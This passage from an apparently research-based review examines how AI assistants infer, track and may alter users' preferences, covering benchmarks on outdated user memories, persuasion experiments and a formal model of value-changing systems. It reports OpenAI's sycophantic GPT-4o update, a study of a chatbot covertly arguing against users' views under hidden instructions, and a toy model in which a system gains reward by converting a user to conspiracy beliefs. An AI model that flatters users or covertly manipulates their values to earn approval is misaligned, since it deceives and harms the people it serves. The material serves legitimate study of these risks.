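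*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how an assistant could help such a person. In each round, the person asks for one of several options. The assistant sees the request and selects either that option or a different one, and the person experiences the result. The assistant never observes how good the result was, so it has to infer this from later requests.

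An assistant can easily help a person who already knows what she wants and only makes occasional mistakes. It can select whatever she has requested most often, and Chan and colleagues prove that its expected total loss stays finite however long the process runs. The same strategy can fail permanently with someone who is still learning what she wants. Suppose a new restaurant is better on average than her usual one, but her first meal there is bad. She goes back to requesting the usual one, the assistant copies her most frequent request, and neither of them ever chooses the new one again.

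An assistant does better if it sometimes tries alternatives on a person's behalf. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person most often requests whatever has worked best so far, the assistant can try alternatives less and less often and still learn to choose the best option almost every time.

They also compared simulated people who learned in different ways as they chose among four options over 50 rounds. Each option succeeded with its own unknown probability. The table shows how many more successes each simulated person had with an assistant than without.

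| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant models the learning correctly | Assistant assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
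| Near-optimal planning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming the person already knew what she wanted made the assistant harmful in four of the five cases. The near-optimal planner needed no help, so even the correct model slightly reduced her successes. In a separate test, a computer estimated the options' success rates from five choices. For three of the five ways of learning, the wrong assumption made these estimates worse than estimates made without seeing any choices.

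An assistant that knows someone is learning may still fail to help her if it is wrong about how she learns. The person in the first row did worse with an assistant designed for any of the other four ways of learning than with no assistant. These simulated people followed simple rules, and the researchers acknowledge that real people may not.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, show that someone who is still learning about a situation can reveal more about her preferences than someone who already understands it. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. Someone who doesn't know may press a button, receive a banana and press the same button again, which suggests that she likes bananas.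 To infer this, an observer has to know which fruit her first press delivered.

In a larger simulation, Giles and Chan used a grid with 25 possible goals, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. When they wrongly treated a learner as someone with settled behaviour, they assigned the true goal a probability barely above 4% after 181 attempts. Treating someone with settled behaviour as a learner was about as bad. Mistakes about one detail of how the person learned had a smaller effect. For one type of learner, the true goal still had a probability of at least 20% in most of the settings they tried.

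The wrong assumption did the most harm early on, before the learner's behaviour had settled. This supports the common approach of letting people practise before collecting data from them. Discounting old choices would also reduce the damage, since later choices reflect more experience. But it would discard the early reactions that Giles and Chan found so informative.

### What choices alone cannot distinguish

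Suppose someone's chance of choosing salad over a burger falls from 90% to 60%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this chance depends on the gap between her scores for the two foods, multiplied by a number β that represents how consistently she chooses. The gap may have shrunk from 2.2 to 0.4, which would be drift. Or the gap may still be 2.2 while β has fallen from 1 to about 0.18 because she is tired or distracted. The formula contains only the product of the gap and β, so both explanations predict the same choices, and more choice data of this kind can't distinguish them.

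Alice's record is different because her chance of choosing salad fell below 50%. Lower consistency can bring a preference closer to an even split but can't reverse it. Her June choices are therefore evidence against noise, but they fit drift and learning equally well. She may now care less about her health, or she may have learned that the burgers taste better than she expected.

Economists can test whether a person's choices could come from one fixed ranking of the options. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains the test using a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose salads cost $4 and burgers $2 in January, and Alice spends $18 on four salads and one burger. In June the prices are reversed, and she spends $18 on one salad and four burgers. Each time, she could have bought the other month's combination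 for $12. Her January choice implies that she preferred the first combination, and her June choice implies that she preferred the second, so her choices fail the test.

Afriat's theorem states that a record fits some fixed ranking, in which more of anything is always better, if and only if it contains no contradictions of this kind, including longer cycles. But we can't tell from a contradiction alone what caused it, and a single careless purchase can produce one. Passing the test also doesn't prove that someone's preferences stayed the same, because preferences can change without producing a contradiction.

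Response times can also help. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a simple transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that has to infer a new person's preferences from examples of their choices. They prove that for some people its predictions stay wrong even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times removes the problem. This limit comes from the network they analyse, since standard statistical estimation can recover the scores from enough choices if β is constant. Response times are useful beyond this network because they help explain inconsistent answers. Quick ones suggest carelessness, while slow ones, like many in the kidney experiments, suggest that the options are close.

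To distinguish learning from drift, a developer needs to know what the person experienced between choices. Learning is the more likely explanation if Alice switched to burgers right after trying a particularly good one, while drift is more likely if she already knew both meals well. The developer could also ask her why she switched, although people don't always know.

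## Tests of AI assistants on users whose preferences have changed

Most AI assistants infer what a user currently wants from the text of earlier conversations, or from notes on them, rather than from numerical scores. To test whether an assistant notices that a preference has changed, researchers need to know the right answer, but real conversations rarely show exactly when or why the change happened. Most tests therefore use simulated users, whose preferences the researchers can change themselves.

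### How HorizonBench works

Li and colleagues published HorizonBench in April 2026 and revised it in November. It has 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations that would fill about 400 book pages. A program tracks each user's preferences and the links between them, and language models write the conversations to match. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five linked preferences, a rate based on the researchers' 13-week study of 160 people. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences. Later conversations may or may not reflect them.

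One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she says that stories and imagery comfort her. By November, after events that include a fire at the restaurant, the program has changed this preference to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a "confidence jolt". The model being tested has to pick the reply that suits her best from five options. The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day. Another tells a story, which she would have liked in September, and the remaining three fit other preferences.

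Including the outdated preference among the answers helps distinguish failures to notice a change from other mistakes. If a model's mistakes had nothing to do with the change, they should be spread evenly across the four wrong answers, with about 25% on the outdated one. In HorizonBench, 41% of the 4,245 questions are about preferences that stayed the same.

### Most errors have little to do with change

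The researchers tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

These low scores partly reflect how the researchers selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the user's history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. Of 45,006 candidates, 9.4% passed, whereas about a third would have passed if the models had guessed at random (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The correct reply must therefore often have looked most sensible even without the user's history. The filter removed those questions and kept ones in which another reply looked better, so a model that falls back on common sense will do worse than chance. When the researchers required only three of the five models to be wrong, average accuracy was about 12 points higher.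 The 52.8% is useful for comparing models but doesn't estimate how often an assistant would misjudge a real user.

Accuracy averaged about 28% for unchanged preferences and 25% for changed ones, a gap of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2), so most mistakes would have happened even if nobody's preferences had changed. An assistant that recorded each preference perfectly but never revised it would get questions about unchanged preferences right and questions about changed ones wrong. No model came close to that pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 54.8% on unchanged preferences and 51.3% on changed ones, and the largest gap, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 6.9 points.

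The gap may grow as assistants get better at finding preferences. It was 5.7 points in a version with shorter histories, where the user had expressed each preference within the previous two weeks.

The outdated answer attracted 29.2% of the errors on changed preferences, instead of 25%. Since about three-quarters of the answers were wrong, the excess amounts to roughly three answers in every hundred. It also depends heavily on which language model wrote the conversations and questions:

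| Model that wrote the questions | Questions | Errors that chose the outdated answer | Gap between unchanged and changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% | 2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% | 2.5 points |

The other two models wrote more than three-quarters of the questions, and on those the outdated reply made up barely more than 25% of wrong answers. The 25% baseline assumes that all four wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. A better baseline would be how often models choose the outdated reply when they haven't seen the history. The gap in accuracy is the more reliable finding because, although small, it is similar for questions written by each of the three models.

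Another doubt about simulated users is whether the events really imply the new preferences. For each of 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the event, and asked them to choose the current preference from five options. The majority chose the intended one 87% of the time, so the events are usually clear enough for someone who knows which preference to think about. But this only shows what people expect of a fictional character. In the researchers' own study of real people, fewer than one event in five was followed by a change of the kind they simulated. An assistant that revised its view of a user after every fire or promotion would often be wrong. It would do better to ask the user, but HorizonBench doesn't allow that.

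### What one added sentence changed

The 25 models were no longer the newest by November 2026, so Li and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. The researchers then removed everything except the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the event or expressed the new preference. This cut the typical history to about 3% of its length, yet the scores were no higher. Finally, the researchers added one sentence in which the user said what her preference had changed to.

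| Evidence of the change in the shortened history | Questions | GPT-6 Astra, without and with the sentence | Gemini 4 Argon, without and with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life event only | 109 | 20% → 47% | 51% → 63% |
| Life event and later conversations | 91 | 35% → 52% | 66% → 76% |
| All | 200 | 27% → 49% | 58% → 69% |

The sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models were not just matching words. They already had all the relevant conversations, so their main difficulty was inferring what the event implied.

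GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had told it the answer. The model therefore has to notice that a preference has changed and also choose the reply that fits the new one, even if another seems better suited to the moment.

### Why retrieval and memory tools did not help

Long histories take a lot of computation to process, so many assistants use retrieval, in which software searches the history for passages that resemble the current question and gives the model only those. Li and colleagues tested searches by keyword and by meaning, each returning ten messages, and also tested using the ten most recent messages. All of these methods reduced accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to between 40% and 43%.

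The reason is that the evidence of a change doesn't resemble the question. Mei Ling's request for encouragement shares no words and little meaning with a conversation about a fire. Keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. Among the errors that remained, the share in which the assistant chose the outdated answer rose from about 30% to between 37% and 47%.

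Tools that build a memory as conversations arrive avoid this problem in principle, because they don't have to wait for a question. But with Mem0, a widely used one, GPT-4.1 scored about 20%, the same as with the full history. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also wrote up to 400 words of notes on the relevant conversations, after being told to record any preference that had changed. They scored 21.5% and 42.0% when answering from the notes, worse than when they read the conversations themselves. A model that doesn't infer the new preference while writing its notes can't find it there later.

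Retrieval works better when preferences stay the same. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested models on 100 simulated users with fixed preferences. In the longest histories, giving the models the five most similar past exchanges improved their answers more than reminding them to consider the user's preferences. A search for food preferences will find an old remark about food, which helps if the remark is still true, but it will find an outdated remark just as easily. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing outdated memories, makes the same point and adds that these memories should be kept as a record of the past.

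### Where other benchmarks agree and differ

In HorizonBench, the user's tastes change, while *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests changes in circumstances. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that she has broken her leg. *STALE* has 400 such cases, each tested in three ways. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest of the ordinary models, at 55.2% overall.

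| Question | New remark concerns the same fact | New remark affects a different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Does she still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Since she cycles every day, can you plan her bike maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |

The model usually recognised that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but often went along with a user who took the old fact for granted. As in HorizonBench, having the new evidence wasn't enough to make the model act on it. This suggests a simple precaution of having the assistant check whether a remembered fact still holds before relying on it.

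Results on the two benchmarks differ on how much a memory tool can achieve. Chao and colleagues found that one existing tool, LightMem, often stored and retrieved the new remark but left the old one in place. When LightMem retrieved an old entry that a new remark contradicted, it flagged the entry as needing an update in only 3.3% of cases. They then built a tool that identifies, as each remark arrives, which older entries it makes invalid. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, from 8.7% to 68.0%.

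Most of the gain came from the first two kinds of question. On the third, which is closest to everyday use, the new tool scored only 32% and 43%. Changes in circumstances may also be easier to record than changes in taste. A broken leg prevents someone from cycling for a while, but a restaurant fire doesn't stop them enjoying stories. Someone who can't cycle may still like it just as much, so an assistant that deleted the preference along with the routine would be removing too much.

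*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is based on 2,500 real conversations with chatbots. In one task, a model receives a new conversation and notes about the user, and has to keep, add or modify entries in the notes. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls if the notes contain wrong entries or lack right ones. GPT-5.2 did best at 0.78, and three other models scored at least 0.75. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a ceiling that even the strongest models reach. But agreement between two human annotators was only 0.84, so models may not have much room to improve.

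These scores are much better than those on HorizonBench, but they combine changed preferences with entries that only had to be kept or added. The users' histories are real, but GPT-5.2 wrote the new conversations from which the models had to update the notes. The changes are therefore simulated, and GPT-5.2, the best-scoring model, may have had an advantage.

Besides failing to update, an assistant can mistake a passing need for a lasting preference. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tracks the two separately. It keeps five written guesses about what the user currently wants, such as "prefers concise answers", and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give more weight to those that best predict her choices. At the end of a session, it moves its long-term record part of the way towards the weighted guesses, and further if the session provided more and clearer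 evidence.

The researchers tested the method on 50 people from the PRISM collection of people's ratings of AI answers. After 20 exchanges, it predicted which answer a person would choose 61% of the time, compared with 54% for the best alternative, a running summary of preferences. The summary adapted quickly but did much worse when people started a new session, often on a new topic. The new method ignored 49% of exchanges, such as greetings or choices between a good answer and a plainly bad one, because they contained no useful evidence. When the researchers made it learn from every exchange, its accuracy fell to 51%, so an assistant that reacted to everything its users did would mistake a lot of noise for changed preferences.

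### Film recommenders and assistants in use

Recommender systems dealt with changing tastes long before chatbots did. In *Collaborative filtering with temporal dynamics* (2009), Yehuda Koren used about 100 million dated film ratings that Netflix had released for a public competition. The usual method predicted a rating from how generous the user was, how popular the film was, and how well the film matched the user's tastes. Koren let the user's generosity, the film's popularity and the user's tastes vary over time, and kept the film's own features fixed. This reduced the typical error from about 0.89 stars to 0.88, a worthwhile gain by the standards of the competition, which offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement on Netflix's own system.

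Koren also tried giving older ratings less weight, but predictions were most accurate with no discounting, because old ratings still contained useful information about users and films even though tastes had changed. His model instead kept all the ratings and attached a date to each. It also captured temporary changes through a separate adjustment for each user on each day, which could reflect a mood or another household member using the account.

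Assistants with access to a user's personal data have more evidence of change, but still miss some changes. In January 2026, Google released Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's emails, photos, searches and viewing history. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists the feature's known problems. Gemini may miss a divorce or a death in the family, and could suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It can also overlook corrections. A user who says she doesn't usually eat steak might get another steakhouse recommendation a week later.

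Google's announcement, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), tells users to correct such mistakes themselves. The added sentence in HorizonBench suggests that corrections should often help, but they can't if the assistant later ignores them. Woodward also describes a man whose phone holds hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini might conclude that he loves golf, when he goes because he loves his son. If the son gave up golf, the father would stop going, but his values would stay the same. The documents show that the problem exists in a product, but neither reports how often it occurs.

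### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of a deployed assistant learning the wrong thing from users' reactions is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

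Companies train such models on several reward signals, each of which scores answers differently. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

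OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback and "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT ...". OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Nothing in either account suggests that users' values changed during those few days. The mistake was to treat a reaction to one answer as a measure of what people want from an assistant over months. Someone may like being told that her business plan is brilliant and regret it after losing her savings, even though she values money and honesty as much as she did before. Giving more weight to recent feedback, a remedy for drift, could not have solved this because the thumbs-up ratings were already recent. Waiting for later feedback would help in this case, but an assistant can also earn approval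 by changing what its users approve of.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the model because of the positive signals from users. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI also says that its understanding of its users was out of date. People were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and the company had not made this a primary focus. This change in use may have happened without any change in people's values. It still mattered for training, because agreeing with someone does more harm when she is deciding whether to stop her medication than when she is choosing a title for an essay.

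## Experiments on whether AI changes its users' values

A company that retrains its assistant on users' latest choices treats those choices as evidence of what users want. If using the assistant has changed what they want, the new data partly reflect the assistant's influence. Tomašev and colleagues call the relationship between users and assistants bi-directional, because users steer their assistants and the assistants may also influence them.

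Suppose half of an assistant's users support some policy, and its answers raise that support by two percentage points a year. After five years, 60% of users will support the policy. The developer could mistake the rise for ordinary drift and retrain the assistant to match it. Giving more weight to users' recent answers, which helps when people change for their own reasons, would make the assistant match the changes it caused more closely.

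To isolate an AI assistant's effect on its users' values, researchers have to assign participants to systems at random, because people who choose to use an assistant differ from those who don't. They need a control group, since news events can change everyone's opinions during a study. They also need to question participants again weeks or months later to see whether a change lasts. And they have to measure broad priorities as well as opinions on a single issue, because opinions can change while values stay the same. Few experiments so far meet all these conditions, and most measure opinions or judgments about particular cases.

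### Opinions and factual beliefs

Writing suggestions from an AI can shift people's opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others saw suggested text from the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. People who saw the suggestions leaned towards the position the model was set up to argue, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards. The survey took place in the same session, so the study didn't measure how long the change lasted. The researchers also chose a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views.

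Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied more stubborn beliefs in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group chatted with it about something else. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant rebound. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Costello and colleagues corrected their data in September 2026, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but did not change the main result.

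These are beliefs about facts. Someone who stops believing that an election was stolen may care about fair elections exactly as much as before.

Opinions on policy seem to revert more fully. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in conversations about British policy. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The AI systems persuaded people more than any group of humans did. Five to ten months later, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

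If the AI systems' effect declined at a steady rate over ten months, about two-thirds of it would remain after two months. Costello and colleagues detected no decline by then, so the longer delay may not fully explain the difference. Evidence against a specific factual claim may have a more lasting effect than arguments about policy.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour by letting participants donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

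The researchers attribute much of the AI systems' advantage to the amount of information they provided, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This suggests that people changed their opinions largely because of new information, which can happen without any change in values. The information need not have been correct, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

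### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to write about or discuss a chosen topic. An assistant in everyday use would have to influence people during conversations they start for their own reasons. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot they built could do this. The 3,160 participants, all registered American voters, used it for four weeks before the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

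In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, each user in one of those two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

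| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words | 212 words |
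| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

The covert argument had few opportunities to work. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings.

But rarity explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument shifted the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for those whose chats had offered the fewest, yet they did not shift any more. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may be much less persuasive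 than a sustained argument.

The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, it would shrink from 21 points to about 3 within ten months. In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that spoke favourably of it. Participants became more positive about social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was 0.10.

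These results make it less likely that covert argument causes opinions to drift slowly without anyone noticing. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income every week and found no clear growth in the gap between the groups. Fading also limits how far an effect can build up. If covert argument moved opinion by 1 point in eight weeks and then faded at the rate that Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, the total would level off at about 3 points however long people used the chatbot. Participants also noticed something, since on average those with the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

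Still, the experiment was too small to detect a drift that would matter over several years. American support for same-sex marriage rose by an average of only about 0.26 points every eight weeks between 1996 and 2022. The margin of error for the covert group's support for the monthly payment was about 2.7 points, ten times as large. The experiment would have needed roughly half a million participants to detect such a slow change reliably within eight weeks.

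### Influence through vocabulary

An assistant's choice of words is part of every answer, whereas basic income rarely comes up in conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied whether people have started to use words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase". They looked at speech because a favoured word in a written text may have come straight from a chatbot. The 2026 revision covers 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes.

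ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so the podcasts provide no control group, and the researchers had to construct a substitute. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they combined words that it neither favours nor avoids, choosing a mixture whose use had changed in the same way as the favoured word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used this mixture to estimate how often people would have used the favoured word without ChatGPT.

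Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcasts than predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, and the increase was clear for 13 of them. In sports podcasts, the use of "delve" fell slightly.

The rise in "delve" later reversed. By early 2026, its use in science and technology podcasts was 15% below the estimate, while words such as "boast" and "meticulous" stayed more common. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also used it less. People can therefore resist AI's influence after they notice it, but they may not notice most of it.

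A randomized experiment with 496 people suggests that users pick up a chatbot's word choices and keep using them afterward. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed the chatbot's word choices.

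Saying "mug" instead of "cup" reveals nothing about a person's values, and three minutes is a very short delay. The vocabulary study still matters because it shows that a chatbot can change people's habits without arguing for anything, whatever the topic of conversation. If assistants also tend to emphasise some considerations over others, users could encounter that emphasis just as often.

### Moral judgments

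Moral judgments are closer to values than opinions about basic income are. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each participant discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots, chosen at random. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules, and the other reasoned as a utilitarian, favouring whatever produces the most well-being overall. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate their inclination to follow rules and, separately, their inclination to maximise well-being.

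The two groups started out alike. Right after the discussions, each group had moved towards its chatbot's approach, and the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to maximise well-being. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

Random assignment makes it clear that the chatbots caused the difference. But no group judged the dilemmas again without a chatbot, so we can't tell how much each chatbot changed people's judgments. Participants had also already discussed the dilemmas they were judging, so they may have remembered their conclusions about those cases without adopting a general principle. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the shifts carried over to evaluations of social and political policies, which suggests that memory is not the whole explanation.

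In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to make the same people judge some acts more immoral and others less immoral. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a neutral chatbot.

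| Chatbot's aim | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgment | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| None (neutral chatbot) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The ratings run from 1 to 9. The chatbot argued for a stricter judgment when someone's rating was below the midpoint and for a more lenient one when it was above, so it always pushed towards the middle. Noise also moves ratings towards the middle, because an unusually low rating is partly due to chance and the next one tends to be higher. If these ratings were as noisy as those in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest of moral dilemmas, a rating three points below average would rise by about one point without any persuasion. The neutral group's average may not show this effect, because its high and low ratings would move in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report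 that further checks ruled out this explanation.

The paper's title refers to moral values, but participants rated particular acts. They also said how severely they would punish each act. The chatbot's overall effect on these answers was small and disappeared within two weeks. If people's underlying values had changed, their views on punishment would probably have changed too, although the researchers note that punishment depends on more than how wrong an act seems.

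People may change their moral judgments without being given an argument. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants received advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and it swayed them whether or not it came with a reason.

### Broad values

Only one of these experiments, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), measured Schwartz's values. In it, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas that other people faced, such as whether to move to another city for a better-paid job. After each dilemma, participants answered a different third of a values questionnaire. Before giving advice on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to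 help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions did not name any values.

The conversations shifted people's priorities towards openness to change and self-enhancement, and away from conservation and self-transcendence. The shift relative to the control group was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and came mainly from self-enhancement. The difference between the groups had almost disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' priorities had converged on a common ranking.

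At the rate universalism rose in the Dutch panel, a change of 0.37 standard deviations would take more than 18 years. A shift that appears and disappears within half an hour looks much more like a temporary fluctuation than drift. The conversations may not have caused all of the shift, because they took about four minutes longer than reading the text, which gave people more time to think. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small, lasting effect.

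A temporary shift can still distort an estimate of users' values. Ordinary fluctuations cancel out when a system pools many sessions, but this shift went in the same direction with all three chatbots. An assistant that learns about its users only from conversations could record the shift every time, and pooling more sessions would not remove it. To detect the problem, the developer would also have to ask users about their values at other times.

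Deliberate attempts to change values can also have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute intervention whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot could do the same by deliberately targeting broad values.

Assistants can also affect the data they collect without changing anyone's values. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Some of the models were personalised using either earlier conversations or a survey about the user. People with personalised models differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. If people confide in one assistant more than another, the two will model users with the same values differently.

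Testing whether ordinary use has a lasting effect on broad values would require a much larger experiment. If value scores varied as much from year to year as in the Dutch panel, each group would need about 28,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, equal to one year's ordinary change in universalism. Few academic teams could recruit that many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could randomly give some of them a different version of its assistant and survey both groups a year later.

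## Formal models of an AI that can change the values it serves

In most of the experiments on persuasion, researchers told the chatbots what to argue for. The results therefore don't show whether a system would learn to change people's values without being told to, if doing so increased its reward in training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses "incentive" for any case where a behaviour increases the reward a system receives during training. The paper treats intent, covertness and harm separately, so a system can have an incentive to influence its users even if nobody designed it to and nobody is harmed.

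Surveys measure how much people change under ordinary conditions. Someone whose priorities would otherwise barely change in ten years might still change them if a system tried many approaches on millions of users and kept those that scored best.

### A decision process in which values can change

Developers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. This model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. They then use training to look for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a number of steps called the horizon.

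The reward function never changes, so the fixed-values assumption is built in. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a set of reward functions, one for each value state the person could be in. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, each action affects both the world and the person:

P(next world state, next value state | world state, value state, action)

In the model, a value state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an outcome, such as beliefs and moods. The person's value state can therefore change with their mood or beliefs even if their values, in Schwartz's sense, stay the same.

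In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show a user called Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he believes them at the next step. If it doesn't, he returns to his original views. His two value states score the system's actions very differently:

| Bob's value state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | 100 |

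Suppose the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it. Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, but once converted, he scores each later one at 100.

| Steps | Total if the system never shows them | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
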